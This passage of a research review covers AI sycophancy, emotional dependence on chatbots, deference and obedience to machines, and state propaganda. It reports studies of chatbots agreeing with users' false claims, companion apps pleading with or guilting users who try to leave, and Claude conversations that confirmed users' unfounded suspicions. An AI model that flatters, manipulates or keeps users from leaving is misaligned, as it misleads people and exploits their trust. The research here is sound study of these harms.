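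Developers also use LLMs as judges during training, and the instructions given to these judges can introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on rules that emphasised one of 20 such qualities or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the qualities wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was modest but had grown throughout training. The researchers had picked these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 random ones had mixed effects.

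### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify, and counted how often models agreed when they should have challenged the user. They chose such claims because counting all agreement would penalise a chatbot for agreeing with people who are right. An LLM scored the responses and matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

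Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, which included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as much older models such as GPT-4o. Some of the Claude models were close to zero. The spread shows that training a chatbot does not inevitably make it sycophantic. On average, models wrongly agreed in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14% when the user seemed open to it.

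Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when the researchers put a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the message. It rose in all 14 models, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference. The effect of describing the user fell by about half or more when a long conversation separated the description from the message.

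The researchers took fictional users from an existing collection of profiles and designed every message to invite agreement, so these rates don't show how often chatbots flatter people in ordinary use. Comparing replies to the same message with and without a description of the user is more informative. Many assistants now store such descriptions to make their replies more useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an assistant may need to leave the description out when a question calls for a factual correction.

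## Emotional dependence on chatbots and deference to their judgement

People who talk to a chatbot every day may come to need it, to trust its judgement over their own, or to do what it tells them. In month-long trials, most people became only slightly attached to a chatbot, though some came to want it more while liking it less. Deference is easier to produce than attachment, since people often accept a machine's wrong answer even when they could have checked it. Fewer experiments have tested whether people do what a chatbot tells them, and their results conflict.

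### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose.

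The researchers measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, based on how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. The average after one week was 1.45, close to the minimum. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month more dependent and lonelier, and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so this pattern doesn't show that long conversations caused the loneliness.

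The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. People assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot for longer than those assigned text (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4), but were slightly less dependent on it, by about a tenth of a point, once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment may distort the comparison, because the voice itself affected how long people talked.

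Dependence did not come mainly from emotional conversation. Participants given personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. Among heavy users, dependence was higher in those given impersonal topics, who often asked for advice and explanations. People may come to rely on a chatbot for everyday decisions without feeling any affection for it.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

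That trial used ChatGPT's ordinary manner as its starting point. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in their life.

The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Meta's Llama model as it wrote:

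new activity = ordinary activity + λ × steering vector

Setting λ, the strength of the steering vector, to 1 made the chatbot very warm, −1 made it cold and formal, and 0 left it unchanged. Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but a steering vector lets researchers increase the warmth in small steps, and users can't override the vector through conversation.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

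| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it for advice and problems | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

All these differences except the one in helpfulness were statistically significant. People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

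Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting, which psychologists also observe in addiction. Talking to a warm version instead of a cold one produced this pattern in about one extra person for every 23, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

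The trial measured sadness and reliance, but a participant could report more of both and still manage well without the chatbot, so these people were not necessarily dependent in the full sense. A month of conversations with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

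Engagement and attachment peaked at a λ of about 0.5, not with the warmest chatbot, perhaps because people find a machine's claims to a rich emotional life off-putting. The researchers also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model behaved like a chatbot with a λ of 0.28. Companies that choose models by users' first impressions could move closer to the peak, because first impressions overstate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later.

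### Emotional pressure at goodbye

At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Some companion apps take advantage of this courtesy. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

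Five of the apps answered with emotional pressure in an average of 37% of cases. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.ai at 26.5%. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, pleaded with him to stay or described grabbing his arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental well-being, never used emotional pressure, so a companion can be friendly without it.

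The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 Americans to test whether the pressure keeps people chatting. Participants talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five kinds of pressure, after which participants could leave or keep chatting.

After the polite reply, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity explained the effect of saying there was one more thing to tell, while anger led people to send more messages after the other tactics. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

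Pressuring users to stay after they have decided to leave is manipulation. Its effect is much smaller than the ratio between the message counts suggests, because people who got the polite reply sent almost no messages. In three-quarters of the conversations that continued after the pressure, the person clearly said again that they wanted to leave. De Freitas and colleagues also report that the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. The study doesn't show whether a few extra minutes each evening would make someone dependent, or whether the companies designed the behaviour deliberately.

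### Reactions to the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model many people loved, provided evidence about emotional dependence on chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought it back after users protested. It removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman told the BBC that losing her AI husband, Barry, had left her in tears.

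Comments from August 2025 show similar distress. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the model to a friend and had cried all morning. Others wanted the old model back as an option or complained that its replacement reasoned badly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. In about 27% of them, the writers expressed a personal attachment to the model, and in 13% they said they relied on it for work or other practical tasks.

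Some people had therefore lost a companion, and others a tool they had spent months learning to use. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger analysis of posts from the campaign, found that about 15% of the posts it could classify described experiences with GPT-4o. A similar share discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and nearly 10% discussed users' rights and the governance of AI.

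The campaign continued after the model's removal. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that in October one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model so that others could run it. OpenAI was then about to shut down the oldest version still available to software developers.

These reactions are the clearest sign that some users had become dependent on a general-purpose chatbot. They don't show how many, because people who felt nothing had no reason to post. According to Small, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by the time it was retired. About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025, and 0.1% of that number would be 800,000 people.

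The users who were attached to the chatbot organised against the company that ran it instead of complying, and in August 2025 they made the company reverse its decision. A company might still exploit such attachment by having the chatbot itself ask users for something, but none of these studies tested that.

### Loneliness as a cause and an effect

Heavy chatbot users could be lonelier because the chatbot replaces friends, or because lonely people seek out chatbots. Or something else, such as losing a job, could both isolate people and give them more time to chat.

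Some evidence suggests that loneliness comes before chatbot companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but did not use them more intensively overall. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether their networks were small before they started.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. People who remained heavily engaged with their companions spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. But early engagement did not predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and final engagement. The final survey measured engagement, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so any of the three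 could have changed first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed that survey.

Randomly assigning people to stop using AI gives better evidence of what AI use causes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Most participants used AI mainly for work and information.

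Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using chatbots for two weeks. These participants also met more people in person, although they worked about as many hours as the others. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. A woman who normally asks ChatGPT how to fix a dripping tap might ring her father instead and end up talking to him for half an hour.

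Two weeks after access returned, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey. Participants also knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to be good for them. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect on loneliness among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but no significant effect on mood or wider well-being.

Trials that give people a chatbot have found smaller effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which people either talked to Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial with the same design and 183 participants, which found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. It also found that, four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming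 than the companion.

These studies suggest that loneliness draws some people to companion chatbots and that long-term use can make people slightly lonelier. A new user with a busy social life may be unaffected after three weeks, but someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking other people for help.

### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

A person can defer to a machine without feeling anything for it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. It leads people to miss problems the aid doesn't flag (errors of omission) and to follow wrong recommendations despite evidence against them (errors of commission).

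In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had only their instruments, while others also had a computer that usually warned them of problems. When the computer missed a problem, its users noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for those without a computer. When it recommended the wrong action, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

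Chatbots extend this problem from monitoring instruments to reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender". Across three experiments, 1,372 people attempted puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

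Shaw and Nave let participants consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. They had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong one to others. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who consulted it accepted about four in five of its wrong answers. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results but did not remove the effect.

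### Biased and flattering advice

People can also carry a machine's errors into their own later judgements. In Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces, described earlier, an initial group judged about 53% of the sets of faces to be more sad than happy. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this small bias and called about 65% of the sets sad. New participants who saw the AI's answers went from calling about 50% of the sets sad to about 56%.

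People who saw other people's answers did not become more biased in this way. Glickman and Sharot suggest that human judgements vary too much for anyone to learn a small bias from them, while an AI's are more consistent. They also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements, so people's willingness to learn from an AI can make their judgements better or worse.

Advice about personal disputes is harder to assess, because no one can mark it right or wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants who received flattering advice became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

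Participants nevertheless rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is a weaker kind of dependence than the kind Fang and colleagues measured, since people can want to use a product again without being distressed when they can't. Users' preference for flattery gives companies a reason to keep it, and training on users' approval can strengthen it. Someone who has quarrelled with his sister may not notice that he is deferring to the chatbot, because it only tells him what he already believed.

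### Deference in real conversations with Claude

Experiments can show that people defer to machines, but not how often they do so in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, AI models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones.

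The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not their own, or take actions they would not have chosen. They treat these as three kinds of "disempowerment potential".

| Kind | What happens | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot may give the user false beliefs | It confirms that the user's relatives and the authorities are conspiring against him |
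| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | He relies on it to say whether his partner is a bad person |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot | He repeatedly sends romantic messages exactly as it wrote them |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases each day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software.

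These figures measure risk, and actual harm is harder to detect. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, the user had done something on the chatbot's advice that went against their own values. Some sent a message Claude had written, then came back to say that it didn't sound like them and that they regretted sending it. Others will have had regrets without telling the chatbot, so the true rates are probably higher.

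Users mostly invited this influence by asking whether they were right, what to say and what to do, and few argued with the answers. In the reality distortion cases, Claude seldom invented facts. It more often agreed too readily with a suspicion the user already had, or claimed to know what another person was thinking.

Users also seemed to like these exchanges. In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had acted on false beliefs, though these users may not have realised that anything was wrong. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, probably because many of them expressed regret.

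The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be misled. Someone who asks for reassurance may reward a kind answer whether or not it is accurate, and no one saw a more careful answer to the same question to compare. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was due to changes in the model, in its users or in who chose to leave ratings.

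### When deference is reasonable

Deferring to a more accurate adviser is often rational. Suppose a man would answer 70% of tax questions correctly and a chatbot 90%. If he can't tell which of its answers are wrong, he does best by accepting all of them. If he overrules it on a tenth of the questions, chosen at random, his accuracy falls to 88%. Checking the chatbot's answers improves his accuracy only if he is more likely than the chatbot to be right on the questions where he overrules it.

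This argument applies even to cognitive surrender. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people gained 25 points when the chatbot was right and lost 15 when it was wrong. If p is the share of puzzles it gets right, access to it improves average accuracy when:

25p > 15(1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above 37.5%. A good chatbot would easily exceed that on such puzzles, so people who trusted it would usually do better than people who worked alone. People who trusted the chatbot in the experiment did worse because the researchers made it fail far more often than it normally would.

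The argument depends on the adviser's record, which people can judge better for some questions than for others. A taxpayer who got wrong advice from a chatbot eventually gets a letter from the tax office, but a woman who leaves her husband because a chatbot called him a narcissist may never learn whether it was right. The chatbot's aims also matter, because a satnav's excellent record doesn't protect drivers once its maker starts taking payments from petrol stations to direct drivers to them.

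Researchers could separate reasonable deference from the harmful kind by varying an adviser's accuracy and seeing whether people notice. People who defer reasonably would follow a chatbot less on subjects where it had often misled them, and would change their minds when shown good evidence against its advice. If people kept following it just as closely after repeated failures, or after learning that a company had paid for its recommendations, they would be trusting it for some reason other than its accuracy.

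Sharma and colleagues add the person's own values to this test. They compare deference to a patient trusting a doctor or a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars, and do not count it as disempowering in itself. Deference is harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to act against their values. A busy man may sensibly let a chatbot draft his comment on a plan to clear a forest, but this becomes a problem if the draft supports the plan and he doesn't.

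### From practical questions to politics and morals

It is still unclear whether people who trust a chatbot on practical questions also trust it on politics. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for recipes and tax returns may also accept its view on immigration, or may think a chatbot shouldn't give one. Earlier work gives some support to the second possibility. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem to depend on subjective judgement.

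However, people who say they distrust chatbots may still be influenced by them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked 767 Americans whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for each side on different occasions. The advice influenced their judgement even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet most said they would have reached the same conclusion without it. In the Claude conversations, some people also asked for moral verdicts without any prompting from researchers.

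These findings show that people sometimes defer to chatbots on moral questions, but not that getting practical help from them is the cause. Kalla's eight-week trial came closer to testing this, because the chatbot that tried to change participants' political views was also one they used for other things. Its effect on their views was close to zero. This counts against the idea that practical help makes people much more likely to defer on politics, though participants may rarely have discussed economic policy with the chatbot.

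Repeated contact did change one kind of belief in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. After four weeks, people who used a warm chatbot believed more strongly that AI systems in general are conscious than people who used a cold one, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no detectable effect. But the warm chatbot claimed to have feelings, which gave people some reason for this belief, and the belief was about AI rather than an unrelated subject.

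A proper test of whether trust in a chatbot's practical help carries over to its political opinions would first give people weeks of such help from chatbots that were either accurate or often wrong. Each chatbot would then offer the same opinion on an unfamiliar political issue. If people with the accurate chatbot moved further towards its opinion, that would suggest their trust had carried over. Researchers would also need to check whether those people had listened more carefully to its arguments because its accuracy had given them reason to.

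### Milgram's experiments

Obedience doesn't require trust or agreement. In 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported an experiment at Yale University in which 40 men believed they were helping to study memory. Each man was told to give another person an electric shock for every mistake, with the shocks rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The other person was an actor and received no shocks.

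When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65%, went to 450 volts, although many sweated, trembled and protested. Their distress suggests that they obeyed while believing they were doing wrong.

In Milgram's later variations, the share of participants who obeyed to the end fell to about a fifth when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and to a tenth when two other apparent participants refused to continue. Nobody went to the end when two experimenters gave contradictory orders. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger ran a safer version that stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the actor first demands to be let out. 70% of participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% at the same point in a comparable version of Milgram's study.

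Milgram thought that people in such situations come to see themselves as instruments of another person's will. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants cooperated because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific purpose. They point out that the last prompt, the only one that is plainly an order, worked badly. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, objects that many participants suspected the shocks were fake, and that those who believed they were real were more likely to stop.

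If people follow anyone in a position of command, they might follow a machine in that position. If they instead follow causes they believe in, the machine would have to represent an institution whose purpose they share, such as a hospital or an army.

### Orders from machines

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency. After a robot led each participant to a meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. In smaller follow-up tests, most people did not leave by the door they had come in through, even when the robot pointed them towards a dark room with no visible exit.

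This behaviour is closer to deference than obedience. Participants probably assumed that an emergency robot knew a safe route, and its directions did not conflict with their values.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Derek Cormier and colleagues tested whether people would obey commands they wanted to refuse. Participants had to rename thousands of computer files by hand, and when they tried to stop, either a person or a small humanoid robot told them to continue. About 86% of those instructed by the person obeyed until the end, compared with 46% of those instructed by the robot. The study had only 27 participants, and the task was tedious but harmless.

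In *Obedience to robot* (2023), Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński put a humanoid robot in charge of a shortened version of Milgram's procedure. Participants were told to press up to ten buttons that supposedly shocked another person, and 90% of them pressed all ten. They may have been obeying the university rather than the robot, since they would reasonably assume that the university's staff had approved the experiment.

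In four experiments with 1,701 participants, Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott found that people were less willing to carry out unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one (*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, 2023). This seemed to be partly because they thought the AI had less of a mind.

None of these experiments had a current chatbot give the orders, so they can't show how people would respond to one that answers their objections fluently. Such a chatbot could give a reluctant participant a new reason to continue each time he hesitated, whereas Milgram's experimenter had only four fixed prompts. But it would also be easier to ignore than a man in a laboratory coat standing a few feet away, just as the experimenter's orders were easier to ignore when he gave them by telephone.

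Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who asked it for commands, called it "Master" and sought its permission for everyday decisions, though this was rare and some of it was role-play. These users chose to defer to Claude and could end the conversation at any time. A delivery driver who follows an app's instructions is less free to refuse, because the company behind the app can stop sending him work.

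## What governments have achieved with propaganda, surveillance and rewards

Government control of the media is the closest thing to a real test of influence over a whole population. Governments with that control can repeat a message for years, silence rivals and punish people who disobey. Their propaganda has changed votes, attitudes and even participation in mass killing. The effects have usually been modest, and propaganda has sometimes backfired. Governments have also got people to obey them without believing them.

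Comparing people who heard propaganda with people who didn't can mislead, because those who tuned in may already have agreed with it. The best studies therefore rely on accidents of geography or timing that partly approximate random assignment, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal or a province that changed its textbooks before its neighbour did.

### Radio in Germany

Radio's effect on support for the Nazis depended on which side the stations favoured. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with good and poor radio reception. While the democratic government was broadcasting political news in its own favour, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations began to broadcast in his favour, and by the election five weeks later,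 radio was increasing support for the Nazis.

The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote in the March 1933 election, up from 33.1% the previous November. Radio can explain only part of the rise, since the Nazis were also arresting opponents and intimidating voters.

As the Nazis consolidated their dictatorship, radio helped them recruit party members. It later incited ordinary people to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that these broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been common, judging by evidence such as medieval pogroms. Where it had been rare, the broadcasts made people less hostile to Jews, even though the government allowed no reply.

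Propaganda can also provoke people it was not aimed at. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues studied Croatian villages that happened to receive Serbian public radio after the war between the two countries. Villages with good reception gave more of their votes to an extreme Croatian nationalist party and had more anti-Serbian graffiti.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

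In April 1994, after the assassination of Rwanda's president, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis died before rebels ended the genocide in July. Most Rwandans got their news from the radio, and the most popular station was Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM). Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

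*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared Rwandan villages whose position among the hills gave them good or bad reception of RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide. It measured participation in the violence by the number of people later prosecuted for it in each village. Participation was about 12% to 13% higher in villages with one standard deviation more RTLM coverage. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

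He estimates that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, a tenth of all those prosecuted. The table divides them by type of violence, with the figure for individuals calculated from his totals.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Due to reception in their own village | Due to reception in neighbouring villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militias | 77,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| Individuals | 432,000 | About 29,000 | None detected |

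RTLM therefore accounts for more than a quarter of militia members but only about 7% of the others. Most of its effect on militias came through neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this happened because the broadcasts won over a few local leaders who then recruited others face to face. Trials on individuals would miss this kind of effect, as they would with social media feeds.

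It is unclear how far RTLM changed what people believed about Tutsis, because the broadcasts also made clear that the new government encouraged the killing and would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property. A listener could act on this information out of greed or fear without hating his neighbours any more than before. Yanagizawa-Drott found suggestive evidence that the broadcasts had more effect where fewer people could read and where Tutsis were a smaller minority.

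Other researchers think the station's importance has been exaggerated. The political scientist Scott Straus examined who could hear RTLM, when it broadcast its messages and what perpetrators said about it. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he concluded that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide and mattered only in combination with other conditions. This is compatible with the later estimate, which implies that nine in ten participants would have joined without RTLM.

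Gordon Danning's objection is harder to reconcile with that estimate. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free speech organisation FIRE, he questions whether the broadcasts caused listeners to take part at all. He argues that radio reception shows who could have listened, not who did. If few people in the villages with good reception were listening, something else about those villages must explain the extra violence. The result for the other station rules out some alternatives, such as a general effect of living within range of a transmitter, but it can't show how many people heard RTLM.

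### Textbooks in China

Schools give a government a captive audience for years. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks in its senior high schools, a few provinces at a time, with the stated aim of shaping students' views. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this staggered introduction to measure the textbooks' effect, surveying about 2,000 students at Peking University.

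An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. In one province, trust in officials averages 50 out of 100 among the last students to use the old books and 58 among the first to use the new ones. Over the same period, it rises from 50 to 53 in a province that kept the old books. Three points of the rise probably reflect changes across the country, so researchers would attribute the other five to the new books.

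The reform often changed students' views as the government intended. Students who had used the new books had more positive views of how China is governed, different views of democracy and more doubts about free markets. But their attitudes towards the environment and ethnic minorities, which the government also wanted to change, hardly moved. Evidence that the students also behaved differently was mixed.

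These students had left school by the time of the survey, so the effect lasted longer than the effects of most chatbot conversations. But they had won places at one of China's best universities partly by learning what their textbooks said, and some may have repeated the approved answers without believing them.

### Uncensored news for Chinese students

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether access to other sources would change views that years of schooling and censorship may have shaped. They studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing over 18 months and gave some of them free software that bypassed China's internet blocks.

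Access alone had almost no effect. About half of these students never used the software, and hardly any of the rest looked at blocked foreign news sites. The researchers then encouraged some students to read the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* by rewarding correct answers to quizzes about its stories. Many kept reading it after the rewards stopped.

Their views changed as well. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, reports that access and encouragement together moved the median student from the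 47th to the 56th percentile across everything the researchers measured. If the answers followed a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.23 standard deviations, roughly seven times the effect of Kalla's eight-week stealth chatbot. The comparison is loose because Chen and Yang's measure includes knowledge and plans as well as attitudes.

Chen and Yang conclude that China's censorship can survive even if many people gain access to uncensored news, because few look for it and those who find it pass on little of what they learn. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we have to carefully think about the demand for information too". A government therefore doesn't need to block every uncensored source, as long as most people stay content with the censored news.

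The rewards changed the students' beliefs only indirectly, by getting them to read. A government could use the same method to promote its own newspapers.

### Obedience without belief

People who live under a government that punishes dissent have good reason to hide what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's wishes because of social pressure. If everyone does it, people who oppose the government may believe they are almost alone.

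Kuran used a simple model to explain how such a society can look stable and then collapse. Suppose ten residents of a town all want the mayor to go, but each will protest only if enough others already are. The numbers they require are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first resident protests, but nobody else will join fewer than two people, so the protest stays at one person.

Suppose one of the residents who needed two others has a bad week and now needs only one. She joins the first protester. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the resident who still needs two, then the one who needs three joins, and so on until nine people are in the square. Nobody's opinion of the mayor has changed. Kuran thought this helped explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part.

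Researchers can estimate preference falsification with a list experiment. They ask half the participants how many of three harmless statements they agree with, and ask the other half the same question with a fourth statement added, "I support the government". Nobody has to say which statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% of people support the government.

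In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that over 90% of Chinese participants said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in list experiments. But high approval under an authoritarian government isn't always false. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions.

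A government may benefit from propaganda even if nobody believes it. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), Lisa Wedeen described how Syrians had to praise President Hafez al-Assad in absurd terms, for example as the country's leading pharmacist. By repeating such claims, people showed one another that they would comply, whether or not they believed them.

The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that dull slogans in every classroom and on every television channel are evidence of a government's power, because only a powerful government can put them there. In his survey of Chinese students, those who were more familiar with the government's messages were no more satisfied with it, but they were less willing to take part in dissent and more likely to think it was strong. A survey can't establish that the messages caused these differences, so the experiments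 in his later paper, *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), are stronger evidence. In them, crude propaganda made people less willing to protest but also lowered their opinion of the government.

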